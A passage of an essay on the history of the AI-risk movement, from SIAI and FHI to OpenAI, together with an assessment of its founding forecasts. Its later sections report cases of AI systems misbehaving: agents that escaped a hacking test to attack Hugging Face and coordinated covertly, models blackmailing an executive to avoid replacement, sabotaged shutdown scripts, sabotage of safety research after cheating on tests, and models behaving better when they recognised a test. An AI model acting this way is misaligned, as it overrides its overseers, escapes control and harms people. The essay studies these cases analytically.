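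Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to the *Book Review* essay, Musk owned a small stake in the company and drew Google's attention by boasting about it to Google's co-founder Larry Page. Hassabis did not fully trust a large corporation with such a technology, so he bargained for a committee to oversee its use and invited Musk to join. The committee, which met at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, no longer exists, and Google has completely absorbed DeepMind. Hibbard had warned SIAI about this kind of outcome in 2003.

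### *Superintelligence* and OpenAI

Most of the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) were familiar to readers of SIAI's work. The book covers the routes to a superhuman mind, the speed of a takeoff, the independence of intelligence from goals, and why almost any goal would lead a machine to seek resources. Bostrom developed the idea that a project far enough ahead could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and take control of the world. He also gave the name "treacherous turn" to Yudkowsky's old worry about a machine that behaves well only while it is weak. He divided the ways of controlling such a machine into those that limit what it can do and those that shape what it wants, and found serious weaknesses in all of them.

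The book was new mainly in its presentation. An Oxford professor had set out the case at length for a university press, with far more hedging than Yudkowsky, and people who would never have read a mailing list bought the book. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, records that Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public. Sam Altman, who was 29 and had recently taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject.

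In a February 2015 blog post, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ten months later he and Musk founded OpenAI with several AI researchers. Emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company show a further motive. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that he doubted anybody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of argument for building AI before a rival does by 2008.

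Another of the emails shows OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, using the community's ideas. Soon after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent sent Musk an essay that questioned whether it was wise to publish AI research openly. The essay came from Slate Star Codex, a blog that many *LessWrong* readers followed. Sutskever replied in January 2016 that if an AI could improve suddenly and a safe one was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. When Yudkowsky gave up open-source development fifteen years earlier, he had given only practical reasons.

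The book only partly explains OpenAI's founding. Musk had been talking to Hassabis about the dangers of AI since 2012, two years before it came out, and distrust of Google alone might have been reason enough to start OpenAI. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". The claim about DeepMind has independent support, but the one about OpenAI rests on Altman's word, and he had an obvious reason to tease Yudkowsky, who was demanding that OpenAI stop.

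Some people in the community accept that they helped both companies and do not regret it. They argue that AGI would otherwise have come from finance or from technology firms that cared less about safety. Nobody can check this, and the argument depends on the companies' early concern for safety surviving the competition between them.

### New institutes and much larger grants

Tallinn, who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, helped to found two more organisations. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price and told him that, in his pessimistic moments, he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. By the time Price described the ride in the *New York Times* in 2013, the two men and the astronomer Martin Rees had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its first executive director,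 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was FHI's administrator, so he and Tallinn link the centre directly to both older institutes.

Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. The institute also has a direct link to the earlier community, though Tegmark and his colleagues brought in many AI researchers who had no connection with SIAI. In January 2015, Musk gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research. Its first grants included $1.8 million for researchers at FHI.

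The largest sums came through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Ord, one of its founders, was at first concerned mainly with poverty. He and many others later came to think that protecting the long-run future mattered more, a view known as longtermism. According to Ough, a leading defence of this view by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill specifically cites *Astronomical Waste*.

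FHI's accounts show what this meant for one institute. The figures come from Sandberg.

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin 21st Century School | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school's programme on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £0.76 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
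| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Open Philanthropy's second grant was about three times the total of the first four entries. By July 2022, it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million. In February 2011, GiveWell asked SIAI whether much more money would lead to much more activity. The staff said they had no immediate plans for that, but that a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars.

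Karnofsky was still questioning MIRI's approach before the grants began. In an October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), he asked whether MIRI's mathematics was likely to help directly and whether it attracted the right people. Yudkowsky answered that he had "never held out much hope" of taking a set of safety results to some random AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world. He thought whoever built the AI would have to understand the problem from the start, though he allowed that this need not happen at MIRI.

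The money also went to AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board. He later said much of the purpose was to take part in the company's early decisions. When former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, Tallinn led its first investment round of $124 million. People disagree about whether this funding made AI safer or only sped up its development.

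### The end of FHI

FHI grew to about 40 people just before the pandemic and had more staff and money than the philosophy faculty it belonged to. Some of its researchers became important in the AI industry. Jan Leike later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, and led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Owain Evans helped write a widely used test of whether models tell the truth. FHI's AI governance team became its largest and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent centre.

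In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. A large part of the £13.3 million was never spent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI's staff blame bureaucracy. One of its administrators invented a unit called the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. One small grant took that much work to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Early in the pandemic, a donor offered to pay for outside software engineers so that FHI researchers could extend their COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world. The university found this too difficult to arrange, so the extension never happened.

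Others partly blame FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm during his time there. It once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thinks the letter set the institute back by about a year.

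In January 2023 Bostrom learned that somebody was about to publish an email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, so he published it himself with an apology. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he had written that black people were "more stupid" than white people and that he thought this was true. He then used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear the sentence. His apology called the email disgusting and repudiated it completely. He added that unequal access to education, food and health care was deeply unfair, and that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Many readers thought the remark about genes spoiled the apology.

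Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it thought his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and denied that the email had played a part. Oxford has not contradicted him, but in its public statement it mentioned only a regular review of how it organises research.

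The dates support Bostrom here, since the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email came out. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, which did similar but more conventional work in the same faculty, outlasted FHI, which counts against the idea that Oxford simply disliked research on the far future. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference in values fits the evidence better than a plot, but it does not explain why nobody on either side repaired the relationship in the three years after the freeze.

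### MIRI's present position

MIRI spent most of the 2010s on mathematics that it hoped would help people specify and control the goals of a superintelligence. In 2017 its leaders began to worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added a second line of research that involved more engineering. By 2020 they doubted that either line would succeed in time.

MIRI now says its efforts failed. It believes the leading companies will build superhuman AI before anyone can align it (make its goals match human values), which by default would lead to human extinction. It thinks the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment. Since the success of ChatGPT in 2023, it has worked mainly on persuading the public and politicians. In 2025 it drafted an international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence and began research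 on an "Off Switch" that would let governments halt AI development. That September, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

MIRI now favours something close to the regulation and relinquishment that *Creating Friendly AI* judged unfavourably in 2001. It admits that it has failed to prevent the danger, but it does not doubt its original reasons for expecting one.

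### Heaven in a computer

Scholars who study the community have mostly asked where its ideas came from and why they spread, rather than whether they are true.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both groups of writers feel alienated from a corrupt world, expect a new and perfect one to replace it soon, and believe that people will live there in purified bodies. In the modern version, the corrupt world is that of flesh, which is slow, forgetful and mortal, and the purified body is software. Geraci also studied roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and users of the virtual world *Second Life*. He argued that such promises also raise the prestige of robotics and AI and help to attract money.

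Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 fits Geraci's pattern closely because it has a world about to destroy itself, a date, and an AI that ends death within days of being switched on. His later views fit much less well. In the apocalyptic tradition the faithful know that God will win, but in 2003 Yudkowsky thought that the most likely saviour, AI, would kill everyone unless somebody solved a technical problem first.

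Geraci therefore explains the hopes better than the fears. He may also explain part of the hopes' appeal, since people who have lost a religion may miss what it promised. But a forecast can resemble a religious one and still be correct. Physicists who warned of nuclear war, for example, also described the end of the world.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to lead AI ethics research at Google, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make a harsher argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a hope that humanity will merge with machines and spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat these as one family of ideas with roots in the eugenics movement, and argue that it is a main reason rich people and companies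 are trying to build AGI. They think promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both draw attention away from people AI harms now, such as badly paid data workers and victims of biased software. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with a defined purpose instead.

The ancestry in eugenics is partly real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. The overlap between the groups is even easier to show, because the same few people moved between the Extropians, SIAI, FHI and *LessWrong*.

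Critics rely on Bostrom's email for the link with race. Ough reports that Torres found the email, and that Torres and others took it and Bostrom's apology as evidence that eugenics motivates longtermism. They also point out that *Existential Risks* lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less talented people might have more children, among its possible crunches. But Bostrom played down this risk in the paper, noting that measured intelligence had been rising and that human evolution was far too slow to matter before new technology overtook it.

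The email is good evidence of what one influential member believed, or was willing to write, at 23, and of what he thought other list members would tolerate. But it is poor evidence of why people fear AI, because Bostrom's argument about extinction counts every future life equally, regardless of race or ability, and Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off doesn't depend on any view of human intelligence.

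James Hughes, Bostrom's co-founder at IEET, and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the thesis in 2023. They accused its supporters of portraying a quarrelsome collection of groups as a conspiracy and of ignoring a long left-wing tradition of placing hope in technology. Hughes was defending his own movement, but he had a point about the quarrels. Goertzel, a transhumanist and self-described cosmist, rejected the Scary Idea, and most Extropians wanted every technology as fast as possible. The bundle includes both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to stop it, so membership cannot explain why anyone chose one side. Good also didn't belong to any of these groups when he described the intelligence explosion.

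The thesis is more convincing as an explanation of how the ideas spread. Transhumanists already expected machines to surpass people, so they were willing to consider arguments that most computer scientists had no reason to read.

### How the field built itself

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues took a more sociological approach in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), published in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper. They examined four activities that sustain the field: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each supports the others. A student might read about the danger on a forum, follow its career advice, win an essay prize judged by people in the field, and then produce research or forecasts that new readers find on the same forum. Members take the field's assumptions with them into jobs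 in companies, universities and government.

Insiders describe the process in much the same way. Sandberg defines field-building as convincing others that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, setting research agendas, founding organisations and helping to direct money. He says FHI did this deliberately, developing neglected topics in a "greenhouse" until they could survive outside it.

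This is the best of the four accounts of how the ideas spread, and it applies mostly to the years after 2012. It cannot explain why anyone held the ideas in the first place. In 2005 SIAI had no prizes and hardly any jobs to offer, and joining it was more likely to hurt a young researcher's career than help it.

People in such a field who share funders and forums may stop noticing the mistakes they have in common. A sympathiser can answer that every new discipline trains its own students and judges its own work, and that some of the field's most important recruits began as opponents. GiveWell turned SIAI down in 2010, and Karnofsky took years to change his mind. But once a former critic has become the largest funder, people who depend on those grants find it harder to tell whether they have persuaded anyone outside the field.

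### Becker's attack on the forecasts

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, is the only one of these writers who mainly argues that the beliefs are false. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the longtermists and the billionaires who want to settle space all share an "ideology of technological salvation". In his account, this ideology reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, suits people who profit from endless growth, and promises an escape from all limits, including death.

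Becker's scientific objections are strongest on questions of physics. He points out that exponential trends always end, that Mars is a terrible place to live, and that Drexler's nanotechnology has never come close to working as he imagined. The last point matters for SIAI because Yudkowsky relied on such nanotechnology for both his original deadline and his story of an AI that takes over in a week. Becker also argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. Hanson had raised a similar doubt in 2008, and Chalmers had tried to answer this kind of objection.

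But the case for danger does not depend on most of the ideas Becker attacks. A machine could be impossible to control even if nobody ever lives on Mars or copies a brain into a computer, and it could do enormous harm with ordinary weapons and stolen money instead of nanotechnology. His account of the motives fits a billionaire who sells rockets or AI, but it fits MIRI poorly, because MIRI has spent years asking the industry's richest companies to give up their most valuable product.

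## How have the founding claims held up?

Becker is right that some of the founders' forecasts failed, but others have held up surprisingly well, and a few are still unresolved. This table shows the status of each in November 2026.

| Claim | Made by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will match the processing power of the brain between 2004 and 2024 | Bostrom, 1998 | Supported |
| Nanotechnology and superhuman AI will probably arrive by about 2010 | Yudkowsky, 1999–2001 | Contradicted |
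| A small team with the right design can build the first AGI on modest hardware | Yudkowsky, 2000–2008 | Contradicted |
| AI that improves AI will set off an intelligence explosion | Good, 1960s; Yudkowsky, 2008 | Undecided |
| A machine can understand human values and still act against them | Bostrom, 2003 | Supported |
| Researchers can work out how to make AI safe before anyone builds it | Yudkowsky, from about 2003 | Contradicted so far |

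### Brain-sized computers

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1997, revised 1998) gives two estimates of the brain's processing power. The upper one multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, for a total of about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower one, 10¹⁴, came from Moravec, who worked out how much computing it takes to do the retina's job and scaled this up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

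Both happened on time. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, and IBM's Summit passed the upper one in 2018. In his 2000 paper *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom had assumed a slower doubling time of two years and expected the upper figure before 2019, which was almost exactly right.

His predictions about software were much less accurate. He made a "wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to copy its methods. He also doubted backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its connections. He wrote that it was fine for a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and that outside specialised tasks it was unclear where the detailed corrections would come from. Companies now use backpropagation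 to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. For language models, ordinary text provides the corrections, because the model's prediction of the next word can be checked against the actual word.

Bostrom may have been roughly right about the amount of computing needed. He wanted machines to learn as a child does. A brain that performs 10¹⁷ operations a second performs about 6 × 10²⁵ in twenty years, and outside estimates for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The match may be partly luck, since his two estimates of the brain's power differ by a factor of a thousand.

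The paper set out a case for superintelligence by 2033, though in 2008 Bostrom added that he thought this less than 50 per cent likely. It also contains a good forecast, that somebody would probably build superhuman machines even if nobody could guarantee their safety.

### Yudkowsky's missed dates

According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Yudkowsky calculated in 1996 that a singularity would occur in 2021. He assumed that once machines were designing computers, each doubling of speed would take half as long as the last. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

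In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. In *The Plan to Singularity* he treated 2010 as a deadline for AI, but by 2001 the deadline had become a forecast that SIAI's AI would reach "transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". All these dates have passed. In 1993 Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

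Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, used several of these misses to argue against trusting Yudkowsky's more recent opinion that AI is almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, took the danger seriously but thought Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. He admitted that he had deliberately picked bad forecasts and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the one about nanotechnology. He included that forecast because, like the later one about AI, it was a confident and unusual prediction that a new technology would soon cause extinction.

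*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* started a long argument. One critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought deference is mainly useful for learning which ideas deserve attention. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but replied that how far to trust his probabilities was a separate question. In a later comment, he wrote that in a second version of the post he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

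Garfinkel was right to separate the two questions. Someone who repeatedly gets dates wrong is a poor guide to future dates, and probably to how confident anyone should be. But wrongly expecting a superintelligence in 2008 doesn't weaken a person's argument about what one would do.

### A brain in a basement

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he pictured the first AGI as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. He imagined a team much like the AGI projects of 2008 adding a few deep insights of its own to published work and writing a program intelligent enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week.

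AI companies took nearly the opposite route, rapidly expanding both their computing and their staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Over fourteen years, that is an increase of between 270 million and 6 billion times. The leading companies also roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025. Hibbard's 2003 guess of $5 billion computers was much closer to what happened than the idea of building AI in a basement.

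Yudkowsky was partly right that the code for a mind could be short. One of his arguments was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the basic design of a mind can't be very long. Garfinkel rightly considered this weak support for such an extreme forecast. But the program that defines and trains a large language model is short. What the model learns takes up most of the space, and learning it requires enormous amounts of data and computing. Hanson had stressed both in 2008, though neither he nor Yudkowsky was thinking of anything like today's networks.

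Better ideas have also mattered a lot. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, better methods cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. A small team can therefore now do cheaply what only a rich company could do a few years ago. But rich companies use the better methods too, on far more hardware. If nobody has yet built a true AGI, a small team could still be first, but it would need a design so much better than everyone else's that it made up for all their computers. There is no sign of such a design.

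### How much of the work AI does

Today's language models contribute to AI research by writing programs and running experiments for the companies that make them, a more ordinary role than SIAI intended for its seed AI. Anthropic tried to quantify this contribution at one of the leading companies in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026).

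Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and engineering work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic rated the work itself, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Anthropic says the AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. The article reports that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5.

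The company assessed itself, using its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The volume of code can also be misleading. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* points out that the real gain in productivity is unclear.

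### How fast the research goes

Estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rose during the autumn. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report found that AI made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

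METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, then investigated from inside the company. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. These figures come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The lower estimates from August and September fall within that range. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could miss the acceleration, because someone looking only at the publicly released models can still argue that the rate of progress has stayed the same. The change becomes clear when the company's unreleased models are included.

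That makes it hard for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of this evidence, according to the evaluators, had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic has promised to treat "dramatically accelerated" progress as a threshold in its safety policy. The term means twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, with automated research as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that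 if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Whether the loop feeds itself

Whether it compounds is the old question about Fermi's pile. AI might double the speed of research once and then add little more, or each gain might produce another at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out which is happening. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and followed a gain of one point around the loop:

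1. A better model makes researchers more productive. Call this gain *r*.
2. More research makes AI methods more efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so the economists assumed that 10 per cent more effort eventually yields about 10 per cent more efficiency.
3. Greater efficiency produces better models. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so it takes an improvement of about 15 per cent to add one point.

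The loop therefore sustains itself if *r* is at least 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimated from companies' reports of their engineers' productivity that *r* has been about 9 per cent since the first coding agents appeared. One point then leads to roughly 0.6 more, which leads to another 0.35, and the process dies out. In terms of the nuclear pile, *k* is about 0.6. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

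Yudkowsky could only assume how strong this feedback would be. Cunningham and colleagues, like several researchers before them, have tried to estimate it, but their answer depends on shaky figures. The economists also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that were right and nothing else changed, *k* would be about 1.2 and the conclusion would reverse. In METR's note *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's findings about Anthropic, published after the paper, make a low value of *r* harder to believe.

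Even a *k* above one might not last. Researchers still have to test their ideas, and in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If AI speeds up the thinking but not the tests, the tests will limit how fast research can go. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can only become twice as efficient. AI might also become very good at making AI programs efficient without becoming much better at anything else.

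In Forethought's paper on the dynamics of explosions, Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation assumed that it would, but training a large model still takes weeks or months.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, raises a different doubt, that an AI might refuse to build a more capable successor because the successor may not share its goals. The people who built the AI face the same danger. The argument neatly applies the founders' own reasoning to AI, but it offers little reassurance at present, since today's models help improve AI on the instructions of the companies that use them.

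The claim of an explosion is therefore undecided. Good and Yudkowsky were right that AI would speed up the development of AI, when few researchers gave it any thought. But the acceleration so far has taken months, and thousands of people have watched it happen. Yudkowsky expected growth to be either nearly flat or explosive, with little in between, so a measured doubling of pace is some evidence against his version. It is weaker evidence about what comes next. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

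### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents left the test environment and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

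This case resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which would have robbed a bank to pay for chess lessons. The agents had a limited task and pursued it by harmful means that nobody had asked for. But they were in a hacking test, so breaking into one more computer was a smaller step for them than it would be for a chess program. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the case as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development, according to PyTorchKR's summary of Anthropic's three measurements (2026).

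The agents surely knew that breaking into a company is wrong. Language models answer questions about everyday morality well, as Hibbard had expected of intelligent machines. *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, shows more clearly that a model can recognise an act as wrong and still do it. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials, and several competitors' models did so in around 80 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead.

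Bostrom's 2003 claim that a machine might understand ethics and still not be guided by it has therefore held up, but the early fear that a machine would confuse happiness with smiley faces has not.

It is less clear that these models have lasting goals of their own. The blackmail scenario left the model few other options, and it may have been continuing a story like the many thrillers in its training data. Shutdown tests are also hard to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, and that the resistance disappeared when they told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority. Omohundro had said his drives would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and a one-sentence instruction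 was enough to counteract the resistance in their tests.

Most agents also behave acceptably most of the time. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its internal agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month, though a blocked action is not necessarily malicious. This is evidence against the idea that every capable machine will constantly grab resources and fight its makers. But we can't infer from it whether a far more capable machine would, because the founders expected a machine with the wrong goal to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. The larger claim, that superhuman AI would be disastrous by default, remains undecided.

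### Theory before experiment

SIAI's technical plans from the early 2000s had little lasting influence. Garfinkel called one of its claims about Flare, the programming language it abandoned in 2003, substantially overconfident. He hadn't read some of the other technical papers properly, but he knew of no promising later work that built on *Coding a Transhuman AI*. No major AI company trains its models to follow coherent extrapolated volition or timeless decision theory, and MIRI says its efforts to solve the problem failed. Legg's 2008 doubts about working out Friendliness without a concrete design have proved justified.

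Experiments on real models have produced results that nobody had predicted. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans (formerly of FHI) and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects. On selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were harmful, including some in favour of AI enslaving humanity. The effect disappeared when the same code was presented as a response to a request for insecure examples to use in a class. What the model learned apparently depended on what the code implied about its author's character.

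Later that year Anthropic found a similar effect in models that learned to cheat on programming tests. The models went on to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. Someone working from decision theory in 2005 would have been very unlikely to arrive at this remedy.

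But the theorists did give experimenters specific behaviours to test for. Long before there were systems to test, the founders had described machines resisting shutdown, deceiving people while still weak, and trying to protect their goals from retraining. In 2001 Yudkowsky also proposed keeping a readable record of an AI's thoughts, which is close to what companies now do when they monitor their models' written reasoning. This became practical only because language models happen to reason in ordinary words, which he had not foreseen.

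The experimental approach has a weakness that he did foresee. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules had reduced such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested. Models behaved better when they recognised a test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.
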